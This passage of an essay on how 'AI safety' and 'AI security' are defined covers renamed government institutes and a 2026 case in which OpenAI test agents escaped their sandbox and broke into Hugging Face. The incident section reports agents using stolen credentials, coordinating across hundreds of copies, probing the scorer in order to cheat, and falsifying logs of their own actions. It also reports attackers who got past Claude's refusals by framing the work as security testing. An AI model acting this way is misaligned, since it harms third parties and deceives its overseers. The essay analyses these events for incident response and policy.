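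DEF CON's 2024 exercise was broader, counting any significant violation of the model card as a flaw. Such a flaw doesn't need to involve an attacker or have a discrete fix. For example, it could include giving an honest customer dangerous storage advice, which none of the three companies' bounties clearly covers.

Google reported that its staff sometimes could not reproduce a flaw even with a clear video of it, and did not know whether the report was wrong or the model misbehaved only once in a hundred attempts. The statistical evidence that DEF CON asked for in its exercise could help, because a researcher who reports three failures in 300 attempts gives the company a rate to check. OpenAI's 50% rule also uses a rate, but only as a minimum for payment.

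If a flaw is defined as a violation of the developer's own model card, a developer that promises very little will have few flaws, even if its model is dangerous. Suppose two vendors sell the same assistant to pool suppliers, and one promises accurate storage advice while the other promises only fluent replies. If the assistant advises a customer to store acid beside chlorine, that is a flaw in the first product but not in the second. Someone other than the developer would need to set a minimum standard before anyone could compare the products by their number of reported flaws.

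## Government institutes that changed "safety" in their names

Several governments had founded institutes with "AI safety" in their names, so they also had to decide what the term covered. By late 2026, Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and the international network that links such institutes had dropped it from its own.

| Body | Original name | Later names |
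|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025), then Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (by October 2026) |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

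An institute can keep doing the same work under a new name, so the name matters less than what the government told the institute to do and what it then published.

### Britain's first definitions

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that the prime minister had announced in April 2023. It opened on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. A paper for that month's summit, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition. Officials therefore wrote working definitions in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023):

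- **AI safety:** understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. The harms may be deliberate or accidental, may affect one person or the whole world, and may be physical, psychological, social or economic.
- **AI security:** protecting AI systems from malicious actors who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. This covers ordinary cyberattacks as well as attacks that exploit how models learn.

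The two British definitions differ mainly in whether AI causes the harm or is itself harmed. The definition of safety is very broad, covering the pool wholesaler's wrong storage advice, a fraudster's use of a chatbot and the loss of jobs to automation. The definition of security covers the theft of a model's weights but not the fraudster, who uses the chatbot without attacking it. Lin and colleagues later separated the two fields by intent, but the British definition of safety includes deliberate harm.

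The institute's remit included both fields. It planned to evaluate four things:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, meaning abilities that malicious people could exploit, for example to build weapons, break into computers or spread disinformation.
- **Societal impacts**, such as biased output, psychological harm, loss of privacy and damage to democracy.
- **System safety and security**, including whether attackers could break a model's safeguards or obtain its weights.
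- **Loss of control**, including whether a system could deceive its operators or copy itself without their help.

The institute was not a regulator and had no say over releases. It also did not intend to declare any particular system "safe".

### The change to "Security"

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

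Kyle (2025) repeated the security reason ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He also had an economic reason. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and predicted that AI would end a decade of slow growth, but said the government had to mitigate AI's risks for this to happen.

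Under the government's 2023 definitions, most of the examples in the announcement are AI safety problems. A criminal who uses a model to plan a chemical attack or produce abusive images harms other people but may not damage the model. The 2023 definition of AI security concerned protecting AI from attack, but "security" in the new name seems to mean protecting the country from people who use AI to cause harm.

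The table compares the institute's 2023 plans with the announcement.

| Topic | 2023 plans | February 2025 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons and cyberattacks | A dual-use capability | Main examples of the institute's work |
| Bias | Part of societal impacts | Outside the institute's focus |
| Privacy and psychological harm | Part of societal impacts | No mention |
| Loss of control | A separate area of evaluation | No mention |
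| Fraud and images of child sexual abuse | No mention by name | New emphasis, with a team for criminal misuse |

Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The 2023 plans partly support Hogarth, since they put malicious use first among the four areas. But they also included tests for biased output and tools to find bias in training data. Kyle's statement can be true only if the institute had done little of this work on bias or meant to continue it without making it a focus. The plans had never listed freedom of speech as a topic, so leaving it out did not change the planned work.

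Later descriptions of the institute cover more than crime. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, its current mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and to develop and test ways to reduce them. Those risks need not involve a malicious person, so the mission would allow work on loss of control. In July 2026, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, still described the institute as a body for both safety and security research. Its entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), attributes the new name to a broader mandate that covers both kinds of risk. This explanation is doubtful, because the institute already covered both in 2023 and the announcement removed bias from its focus. The entry also dates the change to January 2025, a month too early.

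In July 2026 the prime minister moved the institute from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and the public sector's use of AI moved with it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. So the institute still shares a department with officials who promote AI, as it did under Kyle.

### A narrower institute or a clearer one

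Critics objected most to the treatment of bias. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one critic who supported fast action against criminal misuse but feared that the government would leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He pointed out that the government had promised to deal with those harms through the institute. He also mentioned effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

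Bias can cause physical injuries as well as unfairness or offence. If the hospital's X-ray model misses twice as many tumours in women as in men, the missed tumours are medical accidents as well as a biased result. An institute that set aside every study of bias could overlook these accidents.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was more worried about malfunctions. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) observed that all the harms in the British announcement had a clear perpetrator. A faulty AI system in a power grid or a financial market could do great damage without one. The group compared focusing only on misuse to checking who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is safe. The comparison is a good argument against studying only misuse, but the announcement gave weapons and crime as examples and did not rule out work on malfunctions.

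A third objection concerned the institute's agreement to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted this as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security, which it considers dangerous partly because the models are vulnerable to cyberattacks. The government said the partnership's purpose was to assess the risks of advanced AI. Defence scientists could help with that without putting a model into a weapon, so the partnership alone is weak evidence for AI Now's interpretation.

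The best argument for the narrower focus comes from the 2023 plans, in which the UK government wrote that only governments could test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. It also wanted the institute to concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or would not do. A university can measure whether a chatbot writes worse job references for one group of people, but it would have much more trouble judging whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work, since the people who know may not be allowed to tell it. On this view, an institute with limited staff should do the tests that require sensitive knowledge and leave research on bias to others.

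However, others may not be able to do all of the remaining work. According to the same plans, companies carried out most evaluations of the most advanced systems themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Leading companies had promised the institute's predecessor priority access to their models. A university without that access can test a chatbot for bias only after its release, when people may already be relying on it.

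### The American institute's first change

The American AI Safety Institute was part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce. People already disagreed about how much such an institute should cover. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy wrote that some people now took AI safety to include emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. The center didn't mind if the American institute copied the British name, as long as the institute kept working on both misuse and technical faults.

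On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

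National security remained central to the new body's work. The US Department of Commerce gave CAISI these tasks, among others:

- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- Look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems from adversary countries.
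- Compare American and foreign systems and follow the state of international competition.
- Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Neither bias nor loss of control appears among the tasks, although President Biden's 2023 order had mentioned discriminatory output. The word "demonstrable" could exclude risks that nobody has yet shown to be real, but it could also permit work on any risk that a test can reveal.

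Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute as continuing its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risks and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie is right that the government still wanted tests for dangerous capabilities, but Carvao's account better explains the tasks about competition and foreign regulation, which have little to do with preventing harm from AI.

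A NIST presentation from March 2026 supports Carvao. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

- helping the American economy adopt AI
- shaping international conditions to favour American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only the last two resemble AI security in the 2023 British sense, and none mentions weapons or loss of control.

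### What the American centre published

CAISI's publications went beyond the tasks on that list. NIST reported an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI products during procurement. It later assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The tests of Chinese models fit the tasks about foreign systems and competition, but the centre's research blog also has a post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents. Such cheating can occur without an attacker, and many researchers would call it an AI safety problem.

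By October 2026 the centre had a third name, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". An executive order had required federal agencies to use the new term, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people. Marine Corps guidance on the order instead applies "Super Intelligence" to everything that American law defines as AI, which could include a simple program that sorts X-rays.

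This second change had almost no effect on the centre's written tasks. NIST repeats the 2025 list nearly word for word, replacing "AI" with "SI" and references to one NIST laboratory with "NIST staff".

The centre's management changed much more. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. By November the centre had no permanent head. Two former officials said that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The month before, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there because of problems coordinating with the Department of Commerce.

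The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly stopped. Critics of the closer ties with the White House fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the ties to bring the centre more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, so what it studies may depend as much on money as on its remit.

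The centre continued to publish some documents. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from an AI system's help, for example in making a weapon. NIST has also announced the centre's key practices for dealing with incidents during training and evaluation, which are not on its list of tasks. Both documents concern methods. A guide to measuring uplift can help a developer design a test, but the public can't learn from it whether a particular model is dangerous, as they might from an evaluation report.

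The centre therefore still does work that the British government would have called AI safety in 2023, without using the term. The Associated Press still calls the centre "the US center for AI safety" in a headline.

### The international network

Representatives of nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement described the members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). About a year later, at a meeting in San Diego, the members adopted a name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but doesn't explain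 why the members removed the word "safety".

One likely reason is that the old name no longer described its members, since neither the British nor the American body was still an AI safety institute. The new name also avoids a choice between "safety" and "security". Advice on how many times to repeat a test, for example, is useful to a country whether it is worried about terrorists or biased hiring.

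The network kept the same members when it changed its name, and Britain became its coordinator. The members had already shared knowledge about evaluation under the old name. They later met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The new name fits this work well, but an outsider can't tell from it which harms the members want to measure.

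### One Chinese word for both ideas

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", including in discussions of AI, as the Center for AI Policy pointed out when it commented on the British announcement. If a translator uses *anquan* in both versions of the institute's name, the name is the same before and after February 2025, so a Chinese reader could have missed the change.

A translator could also lose a distinction in the British plans from 2023, which state that "Both AI safety and security are in scope." If both terms were translated as *anquan*, the sentence would read "Both *anquan* and *anquan* are in scope." The two official definitions would also appear under the same heading, although one includes psychological and economic harm and the other covers only attacks on AI systems. To keep the difference, the translator has to add an explanation or use a pair of terms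 such as Zhao's *anquanxing* and *anbaoxing*.

The same problem can change what an agreement commits its signatories to. The international network's founders promised a new phase of cooperation "on AI safety". China is not a member, but if it signed a statement with the same wording in both languages, British officials might expect Chinese test results on dangerous advice or loss of control. Chinese officials could send a report on how hackers steal model weights and reasonably say that they had cooperated on *anquan*. They might also expect Britain to share details of its defences, which governments often keep secret. The negotiators could avoid this by listing the tests and information that each side has to share.

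The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so translators of Chinese policy into English have to choose between the two. Suppose a Chinese rule requires companies to carry out an *anquan* assessment before they release a model. An English reader may think of accidents and harmful answers if this is translated as "safety assessment", but of hackers and stolen data if it is translated as "security assessment". Either translation could hide half of what the rule requires. Someone who counted uses of "safety" in such translations to judge China's interest in preventing accidents would partly be measuring the translators' habits.

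## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human telling them to. Both companies had to respond to the incident, which did not fit neatly under either "safety" or "security".

### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw in one target program.

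OpenAI's agents reached the public internet on 8 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. They found login credentials of Hugging Face users on public pages and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They also gained administrator access to one cluster of computers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to concern security tests.

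Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the agents were its own, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

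### The apparent motive

OpenAI and METR explain the attack differently. OpenAI reported that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer and reject any obtained by a forbidden route. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without touching Hugging Face.

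METR based its conclusion on the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes as it works through a problem. It analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the agents, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and because it did not have time to check the results closely.

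On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to hurt Hugging Face. The disagreement matters more for prevention. Developers can reduce the incentive for agents looking for answers by keeping those answers off the internet, but that would do little to stop agents trying to study the scorer.

### A break-in, a disobedient model and a leaky test

For Hugging Face, this was a break-in. An outsider had entered its systems and taken private data, and the company would have had to make the same repairs if the intruder had been a criminal.

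For OpenAI, the intrusion was partly an alignment problem, because its models did something their instructions ruled out. METR found that the agents, in their reasoning, often described the attack as outside the task. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The remark about impossible tasks was often correct. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

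*(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47*

OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating or probing its surroundings, and that such behaviour became more common as training went on. A safety engineer would recognise a hazard here, because OpenAI had given very persistent agents tasks they could not complete and had trained them in ways that sometimes rewarded breaking the rules.

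The intrusion was also a failure of computer security at OpenAI, since the sandbox failed to contain the agents. Even a badly misaligned agent could not have entered Hugging Face's systems from a properly isolated computer. OpenAI's report covers both kinds of failure, with one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment.

### What the published definitions say

Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent, so how the incident is classified depends on whose intent counts. Judged by the intent of OpenAI's staff, who meant no harm, it was a safety failure. Lin's later spectrum supports this reading because it places design flaws and negligence under safety. But the agents chose a target, tried one way in after another and shared what worked. That looks like a targeted attack, which the same spectrum places under security.

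Lin and colleagues name only humans as adversaries, which favours the first answer. The awkward consequence is that the intrusion at Hugging Face would count as an accident, even though hundreds of agents used other people's credentials to copy private data.

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by asking what needs protection, so they can give a separate answer for each company. OpenAI failed to protect the outside world from its system, which is a safety failure. Hugging Face failed to keep an intruder away from confidential data, which is a security failure. But Qi and colleagues define security as protection from *malicious* actors. If the agents were not malicious, Hugging Face's loss falls outside that definition, even though its staff had to replace the company's credentials after the intrusion.

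Their framework does help describe the order of events. They usually describe a security failure that leads to a safety failure, but in July 2026 misaligned behaviour came first and led to a security failure at OpenAI, then another at Hugging Face.

### Whether an AI agent can be the adversary

The intrusion would be easier to classify under both definitions if an AI agent could count as an adversary. Computer security has traditionally counted only people and groups as adversaries, though some writers had extended the term to AI before July.

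The best argument for widening it is that the agents looked for weaknesses as human attackers do, so reasoning about the average case does not predict their behavior well.

One of OpenAI's results shows the difference. After the incident, its researchers repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that customers' models normally have. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. A safety team would rightly call that a large improvement, but the same reduction among the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would still have left about seven. METR traces the first successful extraction of Hugging Face's files to a single agent, and hundreds of others joined in after it shared its discovery.

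The agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, which is close to the "AI self-attacks" on Gekker and colleagues' list of priorities. METR found that some agents had been deceptive, falsifying parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them referred to the automated scorer, not human supervisors.

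There are also good reasons to hesitate. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). METR found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another blocked a proposal to email a dataset's owner because that would have been social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). But such scruples seldom changed what the agents did, and METR found no case of an agent trying to alert a human.

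A developer can also retrain an agent, which it can't do with a human intruder. And if a company calls its own agent "the attacker", people may forget who built it, gave it an impossible task and left it running for days.

These objections concern blame more than defence. To write a threat model, a security team needs to know what an opponent can do and whether it will keep trying. The team can therefore list AI agents as opponents without deciding whether they have intentions. A court or regulator has to decide who should be held responsible for the damage, and an agent can't pay compensation.

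### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic had reported a superficially similar case in November 2025. It said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. The human attackers chose the targets, made the main decisions and got around Claude's refusals by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing.

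| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Human intent** | People chose the victims and wanted their data | OpenAI wanted test results, and nobody chose Hugging Face as a target |
| **The model's part** | It carried out work that its users had disguised | It went beyond the limits in its instructions |
| **Responsible party** | The attackers, with questions for Anthropic about its safeguards | OpenAI, which trained the agents and ran the test |
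| **Remedy at the source** | Ban the accounts, detect misuse sooner and pursue the attackers | Isolate tests better, change the training and stop runs sooner |
| **Remedy for the victim** | Close the flaws and replace stolen credentials | Close the flaws and replace stolen credentials |

The published definitions apply much more easily to the espionage campaign. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, it is a security matter because people intended the attack. Under Qi and colleagues' definition, the deception of Claude was a security failure at Anthropic, and the thefts were security failures at the victims.

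How much of the work the AI did is a poor way to tell such cases apart. Claude worked with little supervision in the 2025 campaign, but banning the right customers could still interrupt it, whereas OpenAI had no customer to ban in the July 2026 intrusion.

Victims have the same remedies in both cases, and may not know at first which one they face. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face assumed that somebody was misusing a model, and guessed that it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an open one without restrictions.

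### What people called it

Hugging Face's disclosure used the language of a break-in throughout, including "intrusion", "attacker" and "adversary". Early press coverage did too. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described a shift from AI-assisted hacking to "AI-led operations".

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) filed its first announcement of the intrusion under "Security". The headline said the two companies were partnering to address a "security incident during model evaluation", but did not say whose models had caused it. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called it a "significant security incident".

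OpenAI added the language of alignment later, in a post that accompanied the technical report on 26 August. The post described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". METR used both security and alignment terms, with "hacking incident" in its title and "misalignment incidents" in its text.

Security specialists mostly used their own field's terms. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for chief information security officers, calls itself an "AI security incident report" and describes the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. Willison preferred "accidental cyberattack", which conveys OpenAI's lack of intent but could suggest that the agents entered Hugging Face's systems by mistake.

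"Rogue" was also popular. It appeared in the headline about OpenAI's model, and in a statement to Reuters, which Willison quotes, the technology chief of the cloud company Modal said that a "rogue agent" had used a customer's unprotected service. The word conveys that OpenAI had lost control, but does not describe the rewards and impossible tasks that encouraged the behaviour.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the company still used the word "Intrusion" in the title of the detailed timeline it published a week later.

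### Who took charge

The label had almost no effect on Hugging Face's repairs. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected computers, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement before they knew that OpenAI was involved.

Safety guardrails hindered the investigation. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands because their guardrails could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company instead used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. METR's researchers had the same problem with OpenAI's filters until OpenAI switched them off for the investigation.

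An OpenAI security team led the company's early response. On 20 July responders stopped the active ExploitGym runs and removed accounts that the agents had created. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the findings, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. Over the following days OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights, which makes sense only if the model itself is part of the problem.

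The outside inquiries were divided along the same lines as the fields. METR examined the agents' reasoning and collaboration, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the breach, the quality of the safeguards and the planned repairs. METR also did not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on OpenAI's own report to understand how the misbehaviour and the sandbox failure were related.

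Helen Toner of CSET asked OpenAI to share far more detail so that others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The Decoder reported that METR called for AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. Both proposals resemble how aviation learns from accidents.

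Schneier, a well-known writer on security, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet. The comparison is unfavorable to OpenAI because the worm's author was convicted despite his good intentions. But he had deliberately released a program meant to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. Schneier also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, so the words people choose for the incident may depend partly on whose agent it was.

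### The warnings before the break-in

The clearest sign that classification affected the response is how OpenAI handled warnings in the weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as an account of warnings that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

In May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded a shared service, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaws and reported one of them to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back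 on the internet the next day.

Those repairs were sensible for a security flaw but did not deal with the agents' tendency to look for another one. OpenAI's report says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time. It doesn't say they would have acted differently if someone had called the event a misalignment incident, and they may simply have underestimated what the agents could do. But a team that saw only a software flaw had less reason to keep the agents switched off after fixing it.

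The same gap appears in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which lists software flaws but has no entry for a model's habit of exploiting whatever flaw it finds. According to Willison, the software's maker later listed eight CVE entries credited to OpenAI. Security teams elsewhere can look up those flaws and install the fixes.

OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is adding a procedure for misalignment to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The triggers will include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, so staff won't have to decide which field an incident belongs to before reporting it. OpenAI is also extending a monitor that reads models' chains of thought to more of its training and testing. Severe alerts go to the safety, security and research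 teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

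## Arguments for and against precise definitions

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face intrusion partly by working around the words "safety" and "security". Others want to settle what the words mean. They mostly argue that confusion about the meanings does harm, but few have measured that harm.

### Searches, jobs and money

Thacker observes that people use "AI safety", "AI security" and "AI red teaming" to mean different things, and concludes that the field needs clearer terms. Without them, he says, learners can't find material, applicants can't tell what a job involves, newcomers don't know which online community to join, and people argue because they define the terms differently. He also expects better labels to improve search results and the data that developers use to train language models.

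The premises are plausible, since among the people Ren and colleagues interviewed about red teaming, one simulated hackers and others monitored lists of keywords. But Thacker gives no figures for how often the names mislead people, and some of the problems are easy to avoid. An applicant for an "AI red teamer" job, for example, can read the list of duties in the advertisement. The argument is strongest for newcomers, who may search for the same phrase online without knowing that it covers several kinds of work.

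Lin and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks require different methods, and that people may choose the wrong methods if one word covers both. They expect separate terms to help researchers choose methods, funders direct money, legislators write suitable rules and specialists work together. They also expect separate terms to increase public trust.

Lin and colleagues argue for these five benefits without measuring them. The claim about funding is the easiest to compare with practice. The National Science Foundation told applicants in its call for proposals that its safety programme excluded research on adversaries, and it did not need anyone else to adopt its definition. The claim about trust is harder to assess. A company might gain trust by explaining how it handles both accidents and attacks, but perhaps just as much if it called all of that work "safety". Lin and colleagues accept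 that a broad meaning of "AI safety" can be useful in public discussion and high-level policy, so their case mainly concerns technical work and detailed rules.

### Rules that leave something out

Qi and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which academics campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming these will cover attacks. Legislators who are used to treating safety and security separately write rules that cover only accidents. The law then doesn't protect against attacks, even though everyone involved may have wanted it to.

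This misunderstanding could happen if neither group asked the other what it meant, but hearings and published drafts give people chances to notice it. Qi and colleagues themselves mention that a panel convened by an American advisory committee openly debated how much the US AI Safety Institute should cover.

Qi and colleagues' closest real example is the American safety rules for medical devices that left cybersecurity out. But they do not report that anyone misread the word "safety", so a better definition might not have prevented the omission.

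They also searched a 2023 technical report on a language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. These counts are weak evidence that AI security was neglected, because a developer can describe attacks under other names, such as "jailbreaks" or "red teaming".

*For Policy's Sake*, by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, argues for separate terms in regulation. The European Union's AI Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The lawyer reports that regulators often treat safety and security as one subject, and concludes that they may put requirements in the wrong place, for example by treating adversarial testing as purely a security measure when its purpose is to prevent injuries.

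The lawyer also worries about Article 13 of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret their output. A company might comply by supplying a plausible explanation of each answer without investigating how the model produced the answer. This concern is reasonable, but defining "AI safety" would not address it, because the undefined phrase is "sufficiently transparent".

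The post contains some first-hand evidence of confusion: the lawyer writes that the vast majority of the policymakers they had spoken to think of alignment as "some sort of security ideal". This is one person's experience, and the post doesn't show that the confusion led to a faulty rule. The post also shows how hard it is to keep safety and security separate. The lawyer lists Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among the provisions relevant to safety, then describes it as the core of the Act's security obligations. The lawyer also uses "security" to mean protection from malicious humans, but one of the examples given is stopping AI agents from copying themselves.

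The *AI Cyber Glossary* from HSCC, an American health industry council, similarly warns that inconsistent terminology "creates real risk" in purchasing, contracts and submissions to regulators. The warning does not include a count of contracts that went wrong.

There is therefore little evidence that ambiguity alone has caused such problems. A researcher could test the claim by asking twenty firms to "red team this chatbot" and another twenty to test whether a particular attacker could obtain a particular file. If the reports varied as much in the second group as in the first, unclear terms would probably not be the main cause of the variation.

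### Rigid categories and gaps between teams

In February 2025, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* paraphrased Chris Sestito, chief executive of the AI security company HiddenLayer, as warning that overly rigid definitions could backfire. The argument is that one failure can involve several kinds of problem, so people who assign each failure to a single category may overlook part of it. Sestito objected to putting one problem "on the bias side" and another "on the content side", and said that this could "get very out of control very quickly".

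Many people count both bias and harmful content as safety issues, so his remark applies only by extension to the boundary between safety and security. He also gave no example of a definition that had backfired. But a precise boundary between teams can leave some problems that neither team handles, as another fictional problem at the pool wholesaler illustrates.

Suppose a customer, meaning to be helpful, emails the assistant a storage leaflet that is ten years out of date. The assistant saves the advice in its memory and repeats it to other customers. The security team has tested for false notes that attackers plant, and the safety team has tested the assistant with an empty memory. Both teams have done the work in their job descriptions, but nobody has tested what happens when the assistant saves bad advice from a well-meaning customer.

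Vague job descriptions could produce the same gap, because each team might assume that the other was testing the memory. The wholesaler needs a manager who is responsible for problems that neither team has claimed. The lawyer who wants separate terms accepts that the terms could reinforce divisions between teams and that engineers often work on safety and security at the same time.

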